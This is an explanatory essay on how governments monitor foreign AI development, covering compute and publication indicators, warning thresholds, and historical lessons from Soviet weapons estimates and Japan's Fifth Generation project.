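# AI foresight observatories: how governments track rival and allied AI development, and how their assessments go wrong

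## What an AI observatory is asked to judge

An AI observatory is a standing government function that monitors AI development at home and abroad and reports its assessments to decision-makers. The offices that do this work go by other names. In the United States they include the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests American and foreign models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

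Governments have long kept this kind of watch on foreign armies. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a chapter from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argues for watching technology too, because knowing the technologies of a rival with nearly equal technical and economic strength matters as much as knowing its political and military institutions. SCSP wants intelligence agencies to draw up an economic "order of battle", the military term for a list of an enemy's units and strengths, covering supply chains, technologies, industries and companies. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, part of the 2021 final report of a US commission on AI and national security, had already urged the agencies to collect more scientific and technical intelligence and hire analysts who could understand it.

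Export controls are the most immediate use for the results. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and whether to tighten or loosen the rules depends on how much Chinese developers rely on imported chips and how close they are to the American frontier. Controls can also apply to models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, under export control, and that the company shut off access for everyone. Defence planners need to look further ahead, because a weapon ordered today will enter service years later and face whatever AI the rival has by then. Assessments of foreign progress also bear on how fast to develop AI at home. A three-month delay for safety testing looks acceptable if the nearest rival is two years behind, but much less so if the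 gap is two months.

### The four questions

These decisions depend on what AI systems exist, how capable they are, how soon the next level of capability will come, and what the systems' owners will use them for.

Evidence alone settles some of an observatory's questions better than others. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA, Heuer (1999) distinguishes data-driven from conceptually driven analysis. Judging whether an army division is ready for combat is data-driven because analysts agree on the procedure, so the answer is about as good as the data. Conceptually driven analysis has no agreed procedure. Two competent analysts can read the same reports and reach different conclusions because their assumptions matter at least as much as the reports.

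Working out which chips, data centres, developers, staff and finished models exist is close to a counting problem, and an inspector with full access could in principle settle it.

Testers can measure a model's capability if they have access to it. The result depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools and computing budget they use to draw out what the model can do. Officials often want the answer as a capability lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level of measured performance and another's reaching it. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put China's lag at about seven months at a congressional hearing in April 2026. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that month, Kyle Chan said "several months or more".

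How far Chinese models lag depends on the test, so a single figure can't describe it. Axios noted that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one general leaderboard and second only to Fable on one for web development. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues for judging risk by what Chinese systems can do as well as by how far behind they are. That seems right for many purposes, because a model that can help an attacker break into a power company can still do so after a better one appears elsewhere.

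Judging how soon the next level will come requires a forecast, usually made by extending a trend. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of compute, the processing power available for training or running AI models, could have foreseen the electricity shortage now facing data centres years in advance. The argument benefits from hindsight, since it leaves out the trends that looked just as steady and then broke. Forecasts also need to be precise enough for someone to check later. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, searched several years of unclassified national intelligence estimates, which give the US agencies' agreed judgment on a question, and found that the agencies seldom used the scale of probability words they had defined. They relied far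 more on words such as "could", which no later event can prove wrong.

The question of use is the most abstract of the four because it concerns plans that officials in the other country may change or may not have made yet.

### What analysts can observe and what they must infer

Analysts rarely observe the answers to these questions directly. They infer a capability or a plan from observable signs called indicators.

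| Indicator | What analysts can observe | What they must infer | Question it helps most with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Shipments, supplier records, buildings, heat, electricity demand | How many chips are running, for whom, and whether for training or for serving customers | What exists; how soon |
| Papers and talent | Authors, institutions, topics, hiring | Whether a method works at full scale; what developers leave unpublished | How soon |
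| Released models | Test scores, price, uptake | The strength of unreleased models; where the ability came from | How capable |
| Contracts | Buyer, supplier, price, stated purpose | Whether the system arrived, works and is in use | What for |
| Human and technical intelligence | A source's account, an intercepted message, a satellite image | Whether the source is honest, well placed and typical | Secret projects; what for |

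Chips get the most attention, partly because they are important and partly because they are the easiest input to see. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the April hearing that compute was the single most important input to winning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint. Because research needs relatively few chips, the paper judges AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past.

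Electricity supply gives a rough check on the chip count. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, needs 1.3 kilowatts, a site with a 130-megawatt supply can run at most 100,000 chips. The site may hold fewer, and the limit changes if the owner has installed a chip that needs a different amount of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes other evidence analysts can use, including infrared images and the records of firms that supply specialised data-centre parts. It also lists ways to evade such methods, such as hiding a site, even under water, or spreading one training run over many smaller sites.

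Papers and personnel records give an earlier view of work in progress. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre, describes a prototype "watchboard" built on data about Chinese researchers, institutions and publications. Its designers hoped it would help analysts anticipate events. SCSP expects foreign institutions to move, restrict, alter or delete open material of this kind once they notice who is reading it, and reports that some sites already require a real name, a local telephone number or an official identity number.

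A released model is better evidence of capability than any paper, because testers can ask it their own questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that observers could also judge deployed systems by their economic effects, and expects developers to deploy powerful systems widely because doing so is profitable. That expectation is weakest for the systems observers most need to judge, since a company may keep its strongest model for its own research and a military laboratory has no customers. For such projects, the paper suggests relying instead on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds financial intelligence, which might reveal chip rentals or a burst of hiring.

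### Capability and intention

Capability is what a state or company could do with what it has, and intention is what it plans to do. Military capability is often good evidence of intention, because governments rarely pay to mass troops and fuel on a border unless they think they might use them. AI capability is weaker evidence, because the same data centre can train a model that designs drugs and a model that picks targets, and often a single model can help with both.

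In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) judges that China is a fast follower in AI and aims to overtake the United States by 2030. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to Chan, they want AI to spread as a general-purpose technology through manufacturing, health care, research and public services, alongside its long-standing military and security uses. Mahmood and Chan can both be right if overtaking means putting AI to wider use. An observatory that accepts Chan's reading should watch factories and hospitals as closely as the largest training runs.

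American analysts may find that reading hard to believe if the laboratories they know best are pursuing general intelligence. This is the risk of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will reason, plan or build as one's own side would. Heuer describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. In 1977, for instance, many US analysts discounted signs of a South African nuclear test site because they thought the country had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. But what mattered was how the South African government saw its own interests. Analysts can make the same error in a technical estimate by assuming that a foreign developer needs as many chips as an American one to reach the same result.

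More evidence does not reliably correct a mistaken assumption. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack, which found that whenever reports of preparations conflicted with a strategic assumption about the enemy, the assumption prevailed. The study shows that analysts can have contrary reports and still fail to foresee an attack. Because it covers only failures, it cannot show how often analysts change their minds in time.

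Rivals can also hide or distort the evidence that analysts rely on. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) defines denial as activity meant to block or degrade intelligence collection, and deception as the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion with information that is false, misleading, or "even true but tailored". Deception can use open sources such as social media. Both definitions depend on intent, which makes them hard to apply to AI companies. A firm that keeps its best model private for commercial reasons hides it from foreign analysts as effectively as a deliberate programme of denial would. Similarly, when a firm publishes only its flattering test scores, it may be trying to mislead a foreign government or only to attract customers.

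### Missed warnings and false alarms

An observatory can fail to report a real advance (a missed warning) or report one that has not happened (a false alarm). McClelland analyses these two errors with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. Evidence varies in strength, but analysts must either issue an alert or not, so they need a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before they issue one.

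Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observatory examines 100 signs of a possible foreign advance in a year, and that 10 of them come from real advances.

| | Real advances flagged | Missed warnings | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 6 | 4 | 9 | 40% | 1.53 |
| Low threshold | 9 | 1 | 36 | 20% | 1.53 |
| High threshold, better evidence | 9 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 2.56 |

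Lowering the threshold catches three more real advances but adds 27 false alarms. Four in five alerts are now false, and a minister who receives them may stop reading. The analysts' skill, shown in the last column as d′, is the same at both thresholds. It is calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of real advances flagged, the false-alarm rate is the share of empty signs flagged, and z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Only better evidence, or better reasoning about it, can reduce either missed advances or false alarms without increasing the other.

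The percentage of correct calls is a poor measure of such an office. At the high threshold the analysts judge 87 of the 100 signs correctly, and at the low threshold 63. An office that never raised an alarm would judge 90 correctly, because real advances are rare.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm missed warnings and false alarms would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the choice as a balance between the probabilities and consequences of both errors, and includes the time a leader needs to respond. In AI, a missed warning can leave a government without defences against a new kind of cyberattack. A false alarm can lead to needless export controls that hurt domestic firms, or persuade officials to cut short safety testing in a race against a rival who is not close. McClelland suspects that agencies reset their thresholds after a well-publicised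 mistake, which makes the opposite mistake more likely. Experiments have found that individual observers shift their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but it remains a plausible guess that whole agencies do the same.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Real assessments do not always fit neatly into either category. An AI assessment may correctly predict a capability but be two years off about when it will arrive, and the date may be what matters most for a chip-export decision.

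### How AI differs from missiles

Much of the method for judging foreign technology comes from the study of weapons, and missiles are the usual comparison. But AI observatories can get direct evidence that weapons analysts seldom had, because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. Testing these models shows only the minimum a developer can achieve, since it may have a stronger model it hasn't released.

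Once a model's parameters are public, the developer's own government is only one of many possible users. CNAS counts the worldwide spread of Chinese systems as a source of risk separate from the Chinese state's deliberate use of them, because other countries can come to depend on these systems without any decision by Beijing.

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, whereas building a second missile costs about as much as building the first. Mahmood describes how a developer can acquire a rival's work through direct theft or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Either can produce a more capable model than an observatory would expect from the developer's chips, papers and staff. An observatory therefore also has to watch laboratories at home, because foreign developers may soon acquire what those laboratories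 build and fail to protect.

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date faster than knowledge of missiles. A missile can stay in service for decades, and an accurate count of launchers is still useful a year later. The America First Policy Institute observes that a new best model appears every month, and proposes a quarterly report to senior officials on international competition. The test results in one report would be at least three months old when the next arrived, which is nearly half of a seven-month lag.

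## Soviet bombs and missiles, 1949–1961

American intelligence agencies made two large and opposite errors about Soviet weapons in the early Cold War. They thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In early 1960, they expected the country to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four then. The agencies have since declassified many of the documents, so readers can trace the analysts' evidence and reasoning in both cases.

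### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The agencies first forecast a date for the Soviet bomb in October 1946, when one paragraph of a report on Soviet weapons predicted it between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the forecast changed. In December 1947 the CIA thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and was almost certain there would be none before 1951. In July 1948 its director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agencies repeated both dates in July 1949 and again on 24 August, five days before the Soviet test. Steury observes that further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

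The analysts began with uranium, which a reactor needs to make plutonium for a bomb. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet mines often worked ore that was 1 or 2 percent uranium. The United States and Britain had taken control of supplies elsewhere, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts used prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a fast programme.

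They then used the American bomb project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one Americans first ran in December 1942. The United States had needed 31 months to go from that reactor to its first bomb test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit.

This assumes that the second country to build a bomb will need as long as the first. But the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, and they had the published American account of the project, help from German scientists, and stolen secrets. Burr (2009) writes that espionage saved them a year or two. According to Steury, the CIA's analysts did not believe that spying had helped the Soviet project at all. They still held that view in July 1950, five months after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist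 who had passed bomb designs to Moscow. An AI analyst could similarly overlook the help a rival gets from distillation.

Espionage explains only part of the error. Without it, by Burr's figure, the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951. That is still about two to three years earlier than mid-1953, but close to the forecast of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which expected a bomb by January 1951.

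Most of the remaining error came from uranium, even though the analysts had good evidence against their own estimate. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making distilled calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. So much calcium of that purity could only be for nuclear work, where it helps separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. A source at the factory later supplied shipping papers for three railcars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

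Calculations from the calcium showed that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Geological figures put Soviet uranium, in stock and in the ground, at only about 2,700 tons, which would last less than four years at that rate. The analysts trusted the geology and concluded that the Soviets could not support a project of the size the calcium implied. But by 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

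Steury suggests that analysts with a scientific background may have been unused to working with reports from spies. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem at the time, blamed hubris. The office responsible also paid the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet atomic project.

When the analysts accepted new evidence, they revised other parts of the estimate but not the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb. In the 1948 memorandum to Truman, they raised their figure for Soviet uranium reserves, and therefore their forecast of how many bombs Moscow could have by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date.

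Reactors of the time used either heavy water or graphite to slow neutrons. By July 1949 the agencies had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, but they had not heard even a poor rumour that the Soviets were making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a covering note that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone, but he warned that the lack of evidence did not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* confirms that a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk made the plutonium for the 1949 test.

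Arneson also wrote that military planners used these estimates and wanted them to err on the safe side, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. Even so, the earliest date was ten months too late. After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only a few months, which is fair for the earliest date. The committee's chairman then read the most probable date aloud, which was wrong by almost four years.

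### How air sampling detected the test

The United States discovered the explosion from radioactive debris, without relying on a theory about Soviet industry. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch such debris, and technicians found traces on them. Burr reports that this was the detection network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

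In signal detection terms, the network had a very low threshold. This was workable because scientists checked each alert before anyone told the president. After the 112th alert, the Air Force collected more samples, and British planes found debris in an air mass passing north of Scotland. The Navy collected radioactive rainwater in Alaska and Washington. A private laboratory and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed the debris separately, and the Air Force's specialists concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimates office had issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

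Air sampling could quickly confirm that a test had happened but could not give advance warning. The network had been operating routinely only since that spring. Officials had begun planning it two years earlier, when most analysts thought a Soviet bomb was far off, in case that forecast was wrong.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American newspapers and politicians accused the CIA of failing to give warning. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, shows that the White House had received several warnings. In December 1955 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they said a launch was possible that year. Soviet scientists had also discussed their plans at international conferences.

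President Eisenhower was therefore much less surprised than the public. His administration had chosen a satellite project with better scientific instruments over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year sooner. CIA officials had warned that the first country in orbit would gain great prestige, but he did not see it as a race. Because the warnings were secret, journalists and most members of Congress assumed the government was as surprised as they were.

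The agencies did less well on timing. In January 1956 CIA scientists thought the Soviets could launch a satellite in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no effort, but no launch took place then. On 30 September 1957, four days before Sputnik, a CIA report gave the impression that a launch was not imminent. An internal review in 1958 conceded that the agencies had estimated when the Soviets could launch a satellite but had never predicted that they would. The launch happened to fall in the year the agencies had named. The difference between what the Soviets could do and what they would do caused far more trouble in later missile estimates.

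### The missile gap

A rocket able to put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) records that in December the agencies moved up their date for the first ten operational Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they added that the Soviets could probably have 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or at most three years.

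Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap". The table shows how the estimates changed and how many launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, CIA or agreed figure | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, CIA or agreed figure | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles possible | – | – | – |
| August 1958 | Up to 500 missiles possible | – | – | – |
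| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | **91** | |

The actual numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that remained secret until 2011. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those for mid-1963 come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

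In a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, issued in August 1958, the analysts explained that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity. They were not estimating what Moscow required or would stockpile, but public debate lost that distinction. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes a confusion between possible and probable forces, and notes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during these years.

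From February 1960 the agencies tried to estimate the force the Soviets would probably build, and counted launchers, which matter more in a war than missiles in storage. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress that the agencies now looked at what Moscow intended to do, and that on this basis there was no missile gap. Senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to make the threat look smaller.

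Factory capacity still shaped the new numbers. Parkinson and Potter report that the low end of the February 1960 range assumed one missile plant and the high end two. According to an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), one large factory could reach a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months, in about mid-1960, and so could have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. A simple calculation gives a similar total. If production rose steadily from zero in early 1959, the factory would make 90 to 135 missiles before reaching its peak and 120 to 180 in the following year, or 210 to 315 in all.

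The analysts had narrowed the search for this factory to a few large plants but had not found it. Even if they had, the calculation would have given only its maximum output, much as a power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. It could not show how many missiles Soviet leaders had ordered.

The strongest evidence for a large order was that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and that about 80 percent of the missiles worked once launched. Analysts reasoned that Moscow would deploy such a reliable weapon widely. But the SS-6 was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas. Each one needed at least five large railway tank cars of propellant and could not stay fueled for long. The agencies knew most of this, but thought the drawbacks would affect where and how the Soviets deployed the missile more than whether they did.

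They also had a sign that the programme was moving slowly. In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts advising the CIA, expected 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme but still concluded that the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962, whereas they had 38 launchers in the middle of that year.

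### Boasts, service interests and missing evidence

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The CIA had its specialists in foreign broadcasts study his claims, and in a paper that June two of its leading missile analysts accepted mass production as fact. Meanwhile, Soviet security forces moved missile equipment at night, harassed Western observers and disguised the postal addresses of missile troops. This secrecy made Khrushchev's boasts harder to disprove, because the Soviets could have hidden any missiles that observers failed to see.

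Each armed service also had a stake in the estimates of Soviet missile strength. A high estimate strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which in Parkinson and Potter's view supported the short-term interests of the services. The Air Force had kept a long list of suspected launch sites to itself until a committee chaired by one of its own colonels demanded to see it.

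An agency's argument could serve its interests and still be right, and the agencies really did disagree about Soviet aims. The Air Force thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority. The CIA expected it to settle for a force large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed certain. British analysts did poorly on shorter-range Soviet missiles, but they judged the ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that assumptions mattered as much as evidence.

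The most useful argument was about missing evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have based ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and listed four others as possible. The Air Force concluded that American spy planes had not flown over the right places, and they had in fact photographed only part of the country.

But a large programme would have been hard to miss. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, used American experience to calculate that 500 operational missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Analysts found no trace of such an effort, which was strong evidence against a force of hundreds but much weaker evidence against a force of ten. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, Army intelligence objected that its colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed negative evidence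 as insufficient. By June 1961 the Army and Navy expected only "a few" launchers that summer, the most accurate estimate anyone made at the time.

Some analysts would have preferred to give no number. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the national estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing note from February 1961, which the CIA kept with its *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). For a less important weapon, he wrote, the agencies could have waited for better information, but the ICBM threat was so serious that they had to give numbers. Defence planners received a range that looked like a measurement but rested mostly on assumptions.

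### Corona and the September 1961 estimate

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August the first successful photographic mission of Corona, a secret satellite programme, returned 20 pounds of film from space. Corona's early pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

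Other sources began to support the same conclusion. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad, killing or injuring hundreds of people. As analysts pieced together what had happened, they realised that the Soviets were already testing a successor to the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM force when he had almost none. Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone would not have settled the question.

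By the summer of 1961 the agencies had identified three ICBM bases under construction and two possible ones. The launch pads resembled one at the test range. Analysts now thought the Soviets had designed that pad for a smaller missile that was still being tested. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. It concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for the next missile.

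The photographs also showed that many places on the earlier lists of suspected sites had no missiles, and that two of the five confirmed or possible bases had never been listed. The agencies believed they now had good coverage of just over half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to build. The upper figure of 25 therefore allowed for bases they had not found, but even this estimate was somewhat too high.

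Its forecast for mid-1963, however, was good. The range was 75 to 125 launchers, and the Soviets had 91. Analysts could now start from construction they had seen. Each base had eight launchers and took about two years to build. For the low figure, they assumed 10 existing launchers and eight new bases, which makes 74 before rounding. For the high figure, they assumed 25 existing launchers and twelve new bases, which makes 121. They still had to guess about undiscovered bases, but the construction they had seen limited those guesses.

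The Air Force dissented again and put the force at about 50, partly because it believed Moscow's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM capability. Yet Khrushchev's behaviour was just as consistent with bluffing. The agencies had been right about the Soviets' many shorter-range missiles. The September estimate listed 250 to 300 launchers for these, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

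### The later underestimates and Team B

After 1961 the United States went from overestimating the Soviet missile force to underestimating how much it would grow. Satellites gave a good count of the missiles the Soviets had, but officials were too quick to treat a low count as a sign of modest plans. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. The Soviets went on to build so many ICBMs that they had more than the United States by the early 1970s.

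Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, made this record public in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared the Pentagon's yearly forecasts from 1962 onward with the forces the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts of missile launchers had usually been too low. This contradicted a popular belief that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. Critics objected that he had started counting just after the missile gap and had left out weapons, such as missile defences, for which forecasts had been too high. Their objection weakens any claim that Americans generally underestimated Soviet forces, but the launcher forecasts he studied were still usually too low.

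In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the agency's secret evidence and write competing assessments, an exercise known as Team B. Its best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, saying its analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

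Supporters of the exercise argued that it forced the CIA to defend an assumption that had already produced a decade of low forecasts. Soviet military writing did discuss how to fight a nuclear war, and the CIA had no better access to the leadership's intentions than Team B. Critics answered that Bush had approved a panel already known for its hard-line views but no equivalent panel to argue that the CIA was too pessimistic.

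Team B's weakest reasoning concerned submarines. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system that could detect American submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. The Air Force had argued similarly about missile bases in 1960. Team B was right to ask whether the CIA understood Soviet aims, but its own answer also relied heavily on assumptions. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since the year Team B reported.

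## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982–1992

Foreign governments misjudged Japan's AI plans even though Japan was an ally and, unlike the Soviet Union, announced its plans publicly. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with knowledge as well as calculate. Many people in Washington and London took the announcement as evidence that Japan would soon lead the world in AI. The project missed many of its goals.

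### What MITI announced

MITI prepared the project with a three-year study and presented the results at an international conference in October 1981. JIPDEC (1982), a computing centre backed by government and industry, summarised the early work in English. MITI and Japanese computer companies then founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the research. The plan allowed three years for initial research, four for building the main parts and three for a working prototype.

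ICOT chose to build its machines around logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the steps the computer must follow, and the computer searches for a chain of deductions that answers a question. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can name Yumi's grandmother without a procedure for finding grandmothers.

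Each use of a rule is one logical inference, and a hard question may need an enormous number of them. Since a computer can try many rules independently, ICOT planned to divide the work among hundreds of processors running in parallel. *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article, gives the prototype's target as 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a typical workstation's rate of about 100,000.

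Building a fast parallel machine was a difficult but fairly well-defined engineering problem. It was much less certain that faster inference would let a computer understand speech or hold a conversation. The 1982 announcement emphasised AI and easier communication between people and computers, but ICOT's researchers soon concentrated on hardware and databases for logic programs. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have misunderstood the researchers' work.

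### The alarm in Washington

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that they had visited Japan and concluded that it was about to take over another technology that Americans had invented. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an extract for a computer magazine, began with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's lesson that knowledge is power.

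Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983 Robert Cooper, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme. Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, urged him to spend substantially more. Battista reminded Cooper of what Japanese companies had done to the American car industry and said that computers would be next.

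Japan's industrial record made the warning plausible. In a September 1982 proposal, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, noted that Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. But that was weak evidence that the Fifth Generation project would succeed, because Japanese firms had learned to make an existing product better or more cheaply, while the project depended on inventions that nobody had yet made.

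Cooper and Kahn also went to Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI, and sure that Japan had taken the wrong technical path. Cooper nevertheless used the Japanese threat to win votes. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, and said he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He may have remembered his doubts as firmer than they were, because the project had already disappointed by the time the historians began work in 1992. His boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, seems to have been genuinely worried. Even so, Cooper's account suggests that officials with good first-hand information let Congress keep believing a less accurate estimate because it helped their budget, much as a high missile count had helped the Air Force.

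### The American and British responses

Congress approved DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in December 1983. The subtitle of DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), included the phrase "New-Generation Computing Technology", which echoed the Japanese project's name. By 1993 the agency had spent $1 billion on the initiative, in addition to its normal computing budget.

DARPA wanted better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and promised each armed service an application. The Army would get a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Planners thought this would need an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists. They estimated that the system would need about 6,500 rules and have to process 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to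 100 a second.

American companies pooled some of their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), founded in January 1983. It had 21 members by 1985 and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress encouraged such ventures in 1984 by limiting the damages they might have to pay under antitrust law.

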